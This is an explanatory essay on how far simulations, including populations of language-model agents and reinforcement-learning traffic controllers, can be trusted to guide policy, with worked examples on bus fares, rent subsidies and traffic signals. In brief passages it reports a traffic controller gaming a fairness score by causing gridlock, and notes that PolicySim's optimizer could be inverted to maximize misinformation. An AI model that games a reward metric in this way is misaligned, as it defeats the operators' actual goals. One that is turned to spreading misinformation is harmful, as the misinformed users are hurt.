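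One problem was that the simulated people's actions matched their beliefs too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and climate-friendly action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among simulated ones given the basic prompt and 0.75 among those given the psychological one. When Li and Ji rewrote a message to argue the opposite, simulated beliefs generally moved in the expected direction, but simulated actions showed no clear pattern. An optimizer that tested policies on these simulated people would tend to favour persuasive messages over, say, cheaper bus tickets, because persuasion would seem to change behaviour.

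Simulated people can also be too alike. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, raised this problem with GPT-3.5, an early model. Suppose 1,000 commuters value a bus trip at amounts spread evenly from $1 to $3, and each rides if the fare is below that amount. Their simulated counterparts' values also average $2 but range only from $1.80 to $2.20. At a fare of $1.75, all 1,000 simulated commuters would ride, but only about 625 of the real ones would.

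| Fare | Real riders | Simulated riders |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 250 | 0 |
| $2.00 | 500 | 500 |
| $1.80 | 600 | 1,000 |

If a city charges $2 today, the simulation matches its ridership exactly. An optimizer maximizing revenue would then cut the fare to $1.80, and the simulation would predict $1,800 a trip. The city would actually collect $1,080, which is a little more than the $1,000 it collected before but far less than predicted.

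Some researchers try to restore the missing variety by building a "digital twin" of each person, which here means a language model given that person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports five systematic distortions in such twins, based on preregistered comparisons with the people themselves. Gupta's September 2026 Science News article, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes a study in which twins did not yet replicate their originals' views. Twins may still be useful where individual errors cancel out, but a platform that chooses a separate feed for each user relies on the individual predictions.

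### Whether plausible agents are evidence

The main arguments for these simulations are that field experiments are expensive and that a rough forecast can be enough. Field experiments also take time, and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access. Someone with 50 possible messages and a budget for testing three needs only a rough ranking. Li and colleagues, who ran the news simulation, present it as a way to narrow the options before a human study, and Zhu and colleagues recommend the same use. Vivalt adds that policymakers often have to act without any trial, and then a forecast only has to be better than their own guess.

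*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that researchers keep mistaking plausible agents for evidence about society. Developers train and judge agents on whether they stay in character and write convincingly, but an agent can do both and still make decisions in a way no person would. Small changes in wording, memory or the order in which agents act can then produce differences that look like effects of a policy.

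They also argue that much of social life depends on the setting as well as the people. The same population may behave differently under different voting rules, prices or recommendation systems, and a simulation in which agents only talk to each other leaves these out. This omission is a version of the boundary problem in Forrester's city model. PolicySim is less open to this objection than most simulations because it explicitly models a recommender and filter that the optimizer can change.

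Li and Tao's point about information applies to the many simulations that announce a new policy by writing it into every agent's prompt, so every agent knows about it at once. Suppose a city offers a rent subsidy to 1,000 families, 60 per cent of whom would apply if they heard of it. The simulation predicts 600 applications. If only 300 families hear of the subsidy, the city gets 180. An optimizer using the simulation would have no reason to spend money on publicity, because every simulated family already knows about the subsidy.

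Defenders of the method reply that better agents will solve most of this. Li and Tao attribute to Jacy Reese Anthis and others the view that the main bottleneck is how faithfully each agent represents a person, and that realistic societies will follow once the agents are good enough. Better agents would help with the link between beliefs and actions, but not with the rent subsidy, since even an agent that behaves exactly like a person will still apply after reading the announcement. Other defenders worry that writing down the rules of the setting brings back the rigid models that language models were meant to replace. Li and Tao answer that assumptions left out of the rules end up in the prompts, where they are harder to check. Forrester made the same argument for preferring computer models to the unwritten models in officials' heads.

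Both sides could accept using a simulation to choose three messages for a trial, because the trial would expose a bad choice. They disagree about letting a simulation replace the trial. The evidence supports the sceptics on this point, because the language models predicted the direction and ranking of effects much better than their size, and a government needs the size to weigh a policy against its cost.

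Commercial interest is growing, but the published work has not reached deployment. MYbank, an online bank belonging to China's Ant Group, helped fund PolicySim, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper, which reports no use on a live platform. Bickley writes that people in polling, market research and public consultation are increasingly discussing "synthetic respondents", and that critics fear a loss of trust if anyone presents simulated answers as public opinion. He adds that companies can change or withdraw a model without notice, so an agency might be unable to repeat a simulation it had based a decision on.

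Ashokkumar's team also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still be able to rank them. PolicySim's optimizer could also be misused. Its reward for limiting misinformation is the fall in the number of misinformed users, so reversing the sign would make it search for the feed that misinforms the most users.

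## Traffic signals trained in simulation

A city can train a traffic signal controller in simulation, install it at a junction, and compare travel times within days. Traffic signals are therefore a good test of how much of a simulated gain carries over to real use, which PolicySim's developers did not measure because they never tried an optimized policy on real users.

### How a controller learns to run a junction

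*VissimRL* (2026) defines a phase as a set of traffic movements that can proceed together without conflict, such as both directions of a main road. Every few seconds the controller observes the state of the junction, typically the current phase and the queue or delay in each lane, and then keeps that phase or picks another. The controller in *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026) can also change the lane markings. It has 36 actions because it combines four phases with three marking options on each of the two roads that a phase serves.

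The reward is often the negative of the total number of cars queuing. Suppose 12 cars are waiting on a main road and 2 on a side road. Every 10 seconds, 2 more arrive on each road, and 10 seconds of green lets up to 5 cars through. A green for the main road leaves 9 cars there and 4 on the side road, for a reward of −13. A green for the side road leaves 14 and 0, for a reward of −14, so the controller does slightly better by serving the main road. This reward ignores waiting time, so a driver who has sat on the side road for five minutes counts the same as one who has just arrived.

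Researchers have tried other rewards. *Unicorn* (2025) also counts queues on the roads leaving the junction, so a controller loses reward for sending cars into a jam there. *Unified Optimization* gives +1 when more vehicles get through than before and −1 when fewer do, and reports that this crude reward worked better than using the traffic measures directly.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes training a controller in SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each vehicle individually. At each decision, the controller reads the traffic from SUMO and picks a phase that the signal's sequence rules allow. SUMO then simulates traffic for a fixed time. After each run, the program uses the stored results to adjust the controller's neural networks.

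Simulated gains depend heavily on which controller the new one is compared with. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3 per cent less delay than fixed timing, but only 34.4 per cent less than actuated control, in which detectors lengthen or shorten each green. In *A Model based Deep Q Learning Algorithm for Traffic Signal Timing Control* (2020), a learned controller was 22 per cent better than a plan that changed only with the time of day, but just 3.9 per cent better than SCOOT, a commercial system that adapts to traffic.

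### When the street differs from the simulator

Most measurements of the sim-to-real gap for signals use a second simulator instead of real streets. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulator, CityFlow, and moved them to another, SUMO. They used ten road networks based on places in the United States, Germany and China, and calibrated the two simulators until average travel times differed by no more than about 19 seconds. They then introduced one mismatch at a time so they could attribute any further loss to it. This design measures only the mismatches the researchers thought to include, and it leaves out pedestrians.

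The results for a single junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, show how abrupt the loss can be. The noisy sensors add random errors with a standard deviation of 5 to their readings.

| Controller | Travel time in CityFlow (seconds) | In SUMO | In SUMO with noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (learned) | 118 | 127 | 1,107 |
| PressLight (learned) | 121 | 129 | 132 |
| Fixed 30-second phases | 184 | 183 | 183 |

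The DQN controller comfortably beat fixed timing until its sensors became unreliable, and then it took six times as long. It let 419 vehicles through in the hour, compared with about 1,370 when the researchers used the best remedy. MaxPressure, a simple rule that needs no training, took 130 seconds with the same noisy readings. It favours the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction.

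PressLight looks safer here, but DQN did better on a three-junction network in the same city. With milder noise, PressLight's average travel time there was 2,208 seconds, compared with 246 for DQN. The two had almost equal scores in the training simulator, so an engineer could not have predicted this gap from those scores. Al Rafi and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so another training run might fail in a different place.

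The delay between a decision and its effect did the most damage overall. Many signals show a countdown before they change, so when a controller decides every 10 seconds, its choice may take effect 40 seconds later, after the queue it was meant for has gone.

*Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (2025) tested changes in driver behaviour by making vehicles in the second simulator brake, accelerate and start more slowly, as they might on wet or icy roads. On a network of three signals, average travel time rose from 121 seconds in the training simulator to 310 in rain and 473 in snow. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because no signal controller can make cars accelerate normally on ice.

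Changes in demand matter most when a junction is nearly full. Suppose a green lets 30 cars a minute through, and 15 a minute arrive on one road and 10 on the other. The first road needs a green half the time and the second a third, so the signal can waste some of the remaining sixth without much harm. If traffic rises by 15 per cent, the two roads need 96 per cent of the time, and timing that did little harm before causes long queues. If it rises by 25 per cent, they need 104 per cent, and no controller can stop the queues from growing. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists demand outside the training set as a key obstacle to deployment. Al Rafi and colleagues used the same demand in both simulators, so their benchmark does not measure how much performance falls when demand changes.

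They also came across a case of Goodhart's law. Their fairness score penalized differences in how many vehicles got through the junction from each road. In a complete jam no vehicles get through from any road, so the differences are zero, and a controller that caused gridlock scored better than one that shared green time fairly. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting.

### Which remedies helped

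The remedies that worked best usually estimated whatever had changed. For delayed signals, two methods predict the traffic at the time the new phase will take effect and choose the phase to suit it. They recovered most of the lost performance, even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the true delay was up to 60. A controller trained with the delay but acting on current traffic recovered much less.

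Varying the simulator's parameters during training, the defence that Muratore and colleagues used for robots, gave mixed results. It cut travel time under DQN at the Bullhead City junction from 1,107 to 142 seconds, but at an uncongested junction in Ingolstadt, with milder noise, it raised travel time from 40 to 108 seconds. A city would therefore have to test this training method as well as the controller.

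Another approach records how traffic responds in the second simulator and alters the controller's actions in the first so that traffic there responds the same way. In *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation*, the best version of this method lowered travel time in rain from 310 to 263 seconds, closing a quarter of the gap. In snow it closed only about a twentieth.

### Trials on real streets

*The Real Deal* (Chen et al., 2022) reviewed the field and concluded that nobody had ever deployed a signal controller trained by reinforcement learning. In September 2022 Fraunhofer IOSB-INA announced in *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* that its researchers had deployed one at a junction in Lemgo, a small German town, and called it a world first. *GuideLight* (2024) still said that there had been no real deployment, so the Lemgo trial was evidently not well known in the field.

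The Lemgo team built a simulation of its own junction, loaded it with measured rush-hour traffic and trained a controller to reduce the travel times of vehicles and pedestrians. A separate safety layer enforced the traffic rules. Müller (2024) explains in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen* that the controller sometimes switched the lights in ways that were optimal for travel time but didn't suit how road users think and behave. The researchers could hardly express that mismatch in the reward, so they blocked those switches directly.

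The team compared the learned controller with the conventional one in nine pairs of periods with similar traffic, each lasting one to several hours. Average travel time fell by about 10 per cent. Google's data on moving vehicles also showed a reduction up to 300 metres from the junction, beyond the range of the team's cameras. *Clever AI-controlled traffic lights trialled* (Mahoney, 2022) reports that simulations had predicted a 10 to 15 per cent improvement in traffic flow, so the real result was close to the forecast.

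Nine comparisons are a small sample. If travel times at the junction vary by 10 per cent between otherwise similar periods, the average of nine differences has a standard error of 10 × √2 / √9, or 4.7 points, and a 10 per cent gain is about two standard errors from zero. The developers also chose the periods and did the measuring. They had planned to equip ten signals but managed only one because of the work needed to upgrade the hardware. *KI-basierte Verkehrsoptimierung* (Eckel, November 2025) presented a controller from another Fraunhofer institute that had not yet been tested on the street.

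Other systems that cities describe as AI work differently, and their results provide little evidence about policies trained in simulation. Surtrac in Pittsburgh schedules greens for the vehicles its sensors detect, and Google's Green Light recommends timing changes to city engineers. In San Anselmo, California, a controller simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted timings. Each simulation starts from the vehicles' real positions, which limits the damage from a poor simulator. U.S. DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports about 30 per cent less time in traffic but names no independent evaluator.

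The British company VivaCity uses machine learning to control signals, and its trials show how much the results depend on the system it is compared with. VivaCity reports that the average journey at a junction in Salford in 2021 took 43 seconds under its system and 55 under the old one, though ITS International's *Vivacity demos AI junction control* noted that the pandemic had made comparisons with normal traffic difficult. In Cambridge, VivaCity's system was compared with MOVA, an established adaptive system that engineers had recently recalibrated, in a trial that VivaCity says an external evaluator assessed. The local public programme Connecting Cambridgeshire reports that the AI did as well as MOVA on vehicle congestion and brought benefits for walking and cycling. The lack of a gain for drivers over a well-tuned system is closer to the 3.9 per cent advantage over SCOOT than to the 46.3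 per cent over fixed timing.

The largest deployments are in China. Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) reports that AI agents adjust signals at more than 1,200 junctions in Shanghai. Average speeds rose by 4.1 per cent at those junctions, 14.3 per cent on 15 main stretches of road and 12 per cent in five core areas. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) reports that similar agents in Beijing's Chaoyang district cut average delay at the main junctions by at least 15 per cent. Neither article describes the agents as trained by reinforcement learning or mentions streets that kept their old signals for comparison.

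### Why signals are easier than housing or taxes

A signal's effects appear within minutes. *Unified Optimization* discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step, which gives an effective horizon of 100 decisions. For a controller that decides every 10 seconds, that is about 17 minutes, so errors in the simulator have little time to build up compared with Forrester's model, in which housing took decades to decay.

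A city can also repeat the test as often as it likes. Suppose travel time varies by 10 per cent from day to day for reasons unrelated to the signal. If the city alternates the old and new controllers over 64 weekdays, or about 13 weeks, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/32), or 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of 5 per cent. One city would need 640 years to collect as many observations of a housing policy that takes ten years to show its effects.

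Such a trial measures the intervention's effect directly, giving a second estimate that does not come from the simulator that chose the policy. Travel time is also easier to measure than welfare, though a city still has to decide how to weigh pedestrians' time against drivers'. If the controller fails, drivers lose some time, but nobody loses a home or a fire company, and engineers can restore the old timing the same day.

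### The traffic that a signal simulator takes as given

A signal simulator usually takes traffic as an input, just as the New York fire simulation took alarms as an input. But faster roads can attract more traffic. Some drivers change their route or the time they travel, and over the years people may accept jobs further away or move to places that have become easier to reach.

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour use a road and the trip takes 20 minutes. A new signal controller cuts the trip to 18 minutes if traffic stays the same, but every 100 extra cars an hour add a minute. The lasting gain depends on how many extra cars each saved minute attracts.

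| Extra cars per hour for each minute saved | Cars per hour | Trip (minutes) | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the simulator's assumption) | 1,000 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 1,067 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 1,133 | 19.3 | 0.7 |

The extra trips are worth something to the people who make them, so the last row is not a failure. But it differs from what the simulator predicted, and the difference matters for other goals, such as cutting emissions. If the controller cuts each car's emissions by 15 per cent but the number of cars rises by 13 per cent, total emissions fall by only about 4 per cent.

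Trials make signals easy to test, but they cannot detect traffic that a controller gradually attracts. The Lemgo team compared periods with similar traffic, which was sensible for judging the controller but excluded any traffic it might have attracted. Alternating controllers from day to day also misses slow changes, because the same people live in the same places whichever controller is running. Models such as UrbanSim include the effect of travel times on where people live, but they have not yet passed a test of predicting what a new policy does.

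Police in Shanghai coordinated 20 signals around a busy hospital after the AI traced congestion there to cars queuing for a full car park. Xinhua reports that average speed then rose by 13.2 per cent while traffic rose by 14.9 per cent. The faster roads may have encouraged more trips, drivers may have switched from neighbouring streets, or traffic may have been growing anyway. Comparing the area over several years with similar districts that kept their old signals could help separate these explanations.

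## What a simulator should show before it guides policy

A rent subsidy, unlike a traffic controller, takes years to show its effects, so a government has to decide how far to trust a simulator before seeing any results of its own. The subsidy is a good running example because American officials once tried one on a large scale, and economists had forecast its effects.

### What a simulated intervention can justify

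Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, want researchers to state which causal question a simulation answers. In their invented example, researchers simulate 1,000 online discussions with and without a program that replies to the first uncivil message. The share of discussions that escalate into severe harassment is 30 per cent without the program and 8 per cent with it, and these two rates answer different questions.

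- Of the discussions that escalated without the program, it would have prevented 1 − 0.08/0.30, or 73 per cent.
- Of the discussions that stayed civil with the program, 1 − 0.70/0.92, or 24 per cent, would have escalated without it.

A moderator investigating one ugly incident needs the first figure, while a designer deciding whether to run the program everywhere needs the second, because it shows that most discussions would have stayed civil without the program. Both formulas assume that the program never makes a discussion worse. If it provokes some users, the formulas give only minimum values.

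In a simulator, researchers can run the same discussion both ways, which is impossible with a real discussion, so no hidden cause can explain the difference. But the resulting estimates hold only inside the simulator, and Goyal and colleagues call them "simulator-conditional". If the real program cut escalation only to 24 per cent, the first figure would be 20 per cent instead of 73, and simulating a million more discussions would not reveal the mistake. Goyal and colleagues recommend simulating bans and other measures that researchers have already studied in real communities, to see whether the simulator at least ranks their effects correctly.

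### Four tests for a rent subsidy

Suppose the average rent in a region is $1,000 a month and the government wants to help the poorest tenants pay it. In one simulator, landlords respond to the extra demand by repairing run-down homes. In another, the number of decent homes is fixed, so tenants bid up the rents. The government can put both simulators through four increasingly hard tests and compare them with a baseline that requires no modelling. The figures are invented.

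| Test | What happened | Landlords repair | Fixed number of homes | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rent today | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $971 (last year's rent) |
| Yearly rent growth over the past decade | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% (the decade before) |
| Effect on rents of a past subsidy nearby | 1% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Effect on rents of a new pilot | 4% | 1% | 10% | 0% |

Comparing a simulator's rents with today's reveals gross mistakes, such as making the worst homes the most expensive, but it cannot distinguish these two simulators, just as it could not distinguish the two-suburb models. Comparing the trend in rents also reveals whether a simulator's homes decay too fast. But if rising wages drove up rents over that decade, the test does not check either simulator's predictions about a subsidy, and the baseline does just as well. UrbanSim's test in Eugene-Springfield was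 roughly of this sort.

The first test that measures an intervention effect is predicting how a past subsidy changed rents. The builders leave the episode out of calibration, simulate it, and compare the result with how rents changed relative to similar places. The simulator with a fixed number of homes fails badly. Even beating a forecast of no effect can be hard, as GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments showed. Passing can be misleading because builders usually know how a past episode turned out and may unintentionally tune their rules towards it, and a language model may have read about it. A simulator that passes may also fail under the new policy's conditions. In the table, the pilot county has few run-down homes left to repair, so the simulator that passed the earlier test badly underestimates the rise in rents.

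The hardest test for a simulator is a forecast published before a pilot starts, because builders cannot tune it to a result that does not exist yet. But one forecast can come true by luck. A simulator whose 90 per cent ranges contain the outcome only 60 per cent of the time would pass a single test more often than not, but it would get at least 18 forecasts out of 20 right less than once in 200 tries. An agency that publishes every forecast next to its outcome would expose this overconfidence and stop builders from quoting only their successes. Even a good record, though, is weak evidence that the simulator can forecast the effects of a policy unlike any it has been tested on.

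### What happened to the forecasts for housing allowances

Ingram and colleagues had wanted to study housing allowances with their model. HUD, the federal housing department, paid RAND to find out by experiment whether allowances would drive up rents. *Experimenting with Housing Allowances* (Lowry 1982), by the same Ira Lowry who had modelled Pittsburgh two decades earlier, summarizes the results. Between 1974 and 1980, more than 25,000 households enrolled in two counties, one around Green Bay, Wisconsin, where few homes were vacant, and one around South Bend, Indiana, where many were. Each household could receive the difference between the cost of a decent home and a quarter of its income, provided its home passed an inspection.

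Barnett and Lowry (1979) collected the forecasts in *How Housing Allowances Affect Housing Prices*. Two of the forecasters, the NBER and the Urban Institute (a research organization in Washington), used simulation models.

| Forecaster | Place | Forecast effect |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Aaron, economist, 1972 | United States | Housing prices up about 10% |
| NBER model | Pittsburgh and Chicago | Average rents down about 3%, but up more than 10% for a fifth of homes |
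| Urban Institute model | Green Bay | No change on average |
| Urban Institute model | South Bend | Prices up 5% on average |

The experiment had no perceptible effect on rents in either county. A forecast of no change would therefore have been at least as accurate as the Urban Institute's model in both places. The result is less direct evidence against the NBER model, which made forecasts for other cities. Both models also predicted sharp rises in some parts of the market and falls in others, but neither happened in either county.

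The simulations had added all the new demand at once, whereas real enrolment grew over several years. Two fifths to half of the renters who enrolled already lived in acceptable homes, and many of the others could fix theirs cheaply, since the median cash cost of the repairs was $11. On average, recipients spent only a fifth of the allowance on housing, so the programme raised total housing demand by less than 2 per cent. RAND estimated that each extra 1 per cent of demand raises rents by 0.25 per cent, which implies that the programme raised them by less than half a per cent. RAND based its estimate on the experiment's own surveys, so it helps to explain the result but does not independently confirm it.

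Both teams of modellers published their forecasts after the experiment had begun. The Urban Institute's 1978 forecasts were milder than those it had made in 1976. Barnett and Lowry thought the change might be due to different starting conditions or to parameter adjustments unintentionally influenced by the interim results. If the modellers had fixed their forecasts before the first family enrolled, the results could not have influenced them.

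### Staged pilots and stopping rules

HUD opened the allowance to every eligible household in each county to learn how landlords would respond. Suppose a full subsidy would raise rents by 10 per cent. A pilot that gave it to one eligible family in 20, scattered across the region, might raise them by about 0.5 per cent, which a survey could easily miss. Such a pilot would show how families spend the money but would make it seem that the subsidy harms no one else.

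A pilot that covers a whole market can hurt people who never agreed to take part. HUD and RAND therefore planned to watch for early signs of trouble, respond with countermeasures, and abandon the experiment if necessary, though they never needed these plans.

A stopping rule works better if officials write it in advance and check how often it would end a harmless pilot by chance. Suppose a government will end its subsidy pilot if rents there rise 3 points more than in similar counties, and the measured difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Over ten independent surveys, a subsidy that doesn't raise rents would break this rule about one time in five. Requiring two high readings in a row would cut that chance to below 1 per cent, and the rule would still stop a subsidy that raises rents by 3 points about 86 per cent of the time.

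Stopping rules catch fast harms that somebody is measuring but miss slow ones. They can also change the pilot's results, because a landlord who expects the subsidy to end next year has little reason to repair a building for it. HUD partly dealt with this by promising ten years of payments and monitoring the markets for about five.

Pilots also take place only where people accept them. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Vouchers and Housing Policy*, someone who helped recruit the sites recalls a town meeting so hostile that it seemed physically dangerous. The team tried several other cities before South Bend agreed. Both sites had fewer than 250,000 people. Lowry judged that a national programme was unlikely to raise rents much even in moderately tight markets, but that judgment does not cover a large city with a severe shortage.

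### Policies that hold up across many models

If the government cannot tell which simulator is right, it can look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them. Methods for decision making under deep uncertainty take this approach when people do not know, or cannot agree on, which model or probabilities to use. Lempert and Popper trace one of these methods, Robust Decision Making, to RAND in the early 1990s, where their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could inform decisions about the next war instead of the last one.

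Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, count *The Limits to Growth* among the predictions whose poor record has discouraged policymakers from thinking far ahead. In their alternative, people propose a strategy, a computer runs it under a great many assumptions to find those under which it fails, and people revise the strategy and try again. Unlike Miller's search on World3, this search looks for assumptions that would break a policy rather than a forecast.

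Here is a small version for the rent subsidy, with invented net benefits in millions of dollars a year. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best of the three under the same assumption.

| Policy | Landlords repair homes | Rents rise somewhat | Rents absorb most of the money | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full subsidy at once | 10 | 4 | −8 | 9 |
| Small permanent subsidy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
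| Phase in over five years, pausing if rents climb | 8 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

An optimizer that used only the first simulator would choose the full subsidy. The phased subsidy is never the best policy but always comes close, because it responds to events. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives a similar example from climate policy, a safety valve that keeps emission cuts from becoming too expensive.

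This method shows when a policy's success depends on one contested assumption. Like an ensemble, it misses whatever all the models leave out. If none of them lets families move in from other regions, a policy can look robust in every column and still attract more applicants than the government can pay for. Including a column for one far-fetched assumption can also make every ambitious policy look reckless. People also have to make the political decision of how bad an outcome to accept.

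### Who may question the model, and who answers for it

The simulators officials now consider are often populations of language-model agents. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three preconditions for using them. The last two columns apply these preconditions to problems that arose in earlier cases or could easily arise.

| Precondition | What it requires | What it could catch | What it could miss |
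|---|---|---|---|
| Do not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings | Builders check results against people's own accounts and state prominently where the simulation does not apply | Preference lists that record segregation as taste, as in San Francisco | Citywide effects too small for any resident to notice |
| Do not simulate people without their participation | They help choose scenarios, behavioural assumptions and outcomes before anyone builds the model | A simulated subsidy that every family has heard of | The concerns of people nobody invited |
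| Do not simulate without accountability | The record names who made each choice, the sponsor does not control validation, and affected people can formally contest the result | A sponsor who runs only favourable scenarios | Assumptions that the validator shares with the builder |

A disagreement between a simulation and a community's reports is a good reason to investigate both. Luo and colleagues go too far in treating any such disagreement as a failure of the model. Tenants know better than any modeller how their landlords behave, but they could not have told whether allowances had moved the average rent by half a per cent.

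Their other main worry is that an accurate simulator can do harm. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a city design better services, or help a hostile government find the most effective way to deport people. Passing harder validation tests would make the simulator more useful for both purposes. They also ask developers to keep public reports on who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and how it succeeded or failed in use.

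English law already gives some outsiders a right to rerun a model. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which drugs are worth their cost, had given the drug company Eisai a read-only copy of the model it used to assess an Alzheimer's drug. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled this unfair. According to the Legal Action Group, a legal charity, the judges held that Eisai needed a version it could run with different inputs and assumptions to test the model's reliability. They did not think the extra time and cost justified withholding it, though releasing it might have added two to three months to the process. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE then accepted that it must give such versions to the parties it consults if they ask.

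With the same right, a tenants' group could replace the assumption that landlords repair homes and see the forecast rent increase go from 1 to 10 per cent. The committee that judged Forrester's model of Lowell had no practical way to do this. Eisai could afford analysts, but a tenants' group would probably need the government to pay for one. An agency also could not release a simulator that ran on a language model that the model's owner had since withdrawn.

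### Simulation as an aid to discussion

In a slide presentation, Lempert (2015) recommended using computers to help people discuss a decision, "not to dictate conclusions". *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of such work with a university's emergency planners. The first prototype simulated how students might misread a lockdown announcement and spread rumours online. The planners doubted it because nobody could check it against real behaviour. The researchers then simulated evacuating the annual graduation ceremony, an event everyone could watch.

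At the ceremony in May 2025, the worst congestion formed where students went to find their families, whom the simulation had left out. The researchers added them, which brought the simulated crowd to about 13,000. One planner said the simulation then matched the 20 minutes people normally take to leave, and that this gave the team some baseline trust. The planners then simulated severe weather and bomb threats. In the weather scenario, opening an unused exit cut the time needed to evacuate 80 per cent of the crowd by 23 per cent, while moving the staff who direct the crowd made little difference. The university changed its staff training and emergency procedures and began a formal review of the exit.

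The planners based their trust on the easiest of the four tests. Matching an ordinary departure is weak evidence that a simulation can predict how people would behave during a bomb threat, and the researchers had no chance to observe a crowd in danger. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), a later system by members of the same group, let five planners change a simulated evacuation as it ran and question the agents about their choices. When a simulated gunman attacked, the agents gathered in orderly formations instead of scattering. One planner questioned them and found that they were trying to reach agreement with their groups before moving. *WhatIf* used a smaller language model, so the earlier simulation may not have had this fault.

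The planners' most useful discovery with *WhatIf* came when they noticed agents with limited mobility crossing the whole stadium because only one exit was accessible. This discovery did not depend on realistic behaviour, and anyone can confirm it by looking at the exits. Used this way, a simulation raises a question that people can answer by other means. The study had no comparison group, however, so the planners might have found the same problem by meeting around a map. The researchers say *WhatIf* is not meant to produce forecasts. But it displays evacuation times and casualty rates for each plan, and planners who see fewer simulated deaths under one plan may find it hard not to treat that as a forecast.

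### When a pilot is too slow or impossible

The housing experiment supports the complaint that pilots are slow. Congress authorized the research programme in 1970, and the final report appeared in 1982. According to Eriksen and Ross, the United States shifted from building subsidized homes towards rent vouchers in 1974, the year the first families enrolled in the experiment and before it had results. A government that has to act sooner can phase a policy in and use early results. HUD could have done this by 1979, when RAND reported no significant effect on rents.

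Some policies cannot be piloted. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically stage a real emergency to see how a crowd responds, and a government cannot learn much about how a new currency would affect the nation by trying it in one town. An evacuation drill can test whether staff follow their instructions, but not whether a frightened crowd will. Evidence for such policies has to come from past interventions elsewhere, even when they are imperfect matches, and reversible policies become more attractive.

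Forrester's point applies here too, because officials who ignore simulators still rely on forecasts. Aaron estimated a 10 per cent rise without simulating the housing market, and that estimate was further from the result than the Urban Institute's averages. A government that requires simulators to pass every test but doesn't test experts' hunches will favour the hunches. It would be fairer to record both forecasts before the pilot and score them in the same way.

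The amount of evidence required should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. A simulator that has only matched past trends may be good enough for choosing which county should host a pilot, but not for deciding whether to start a national programme.
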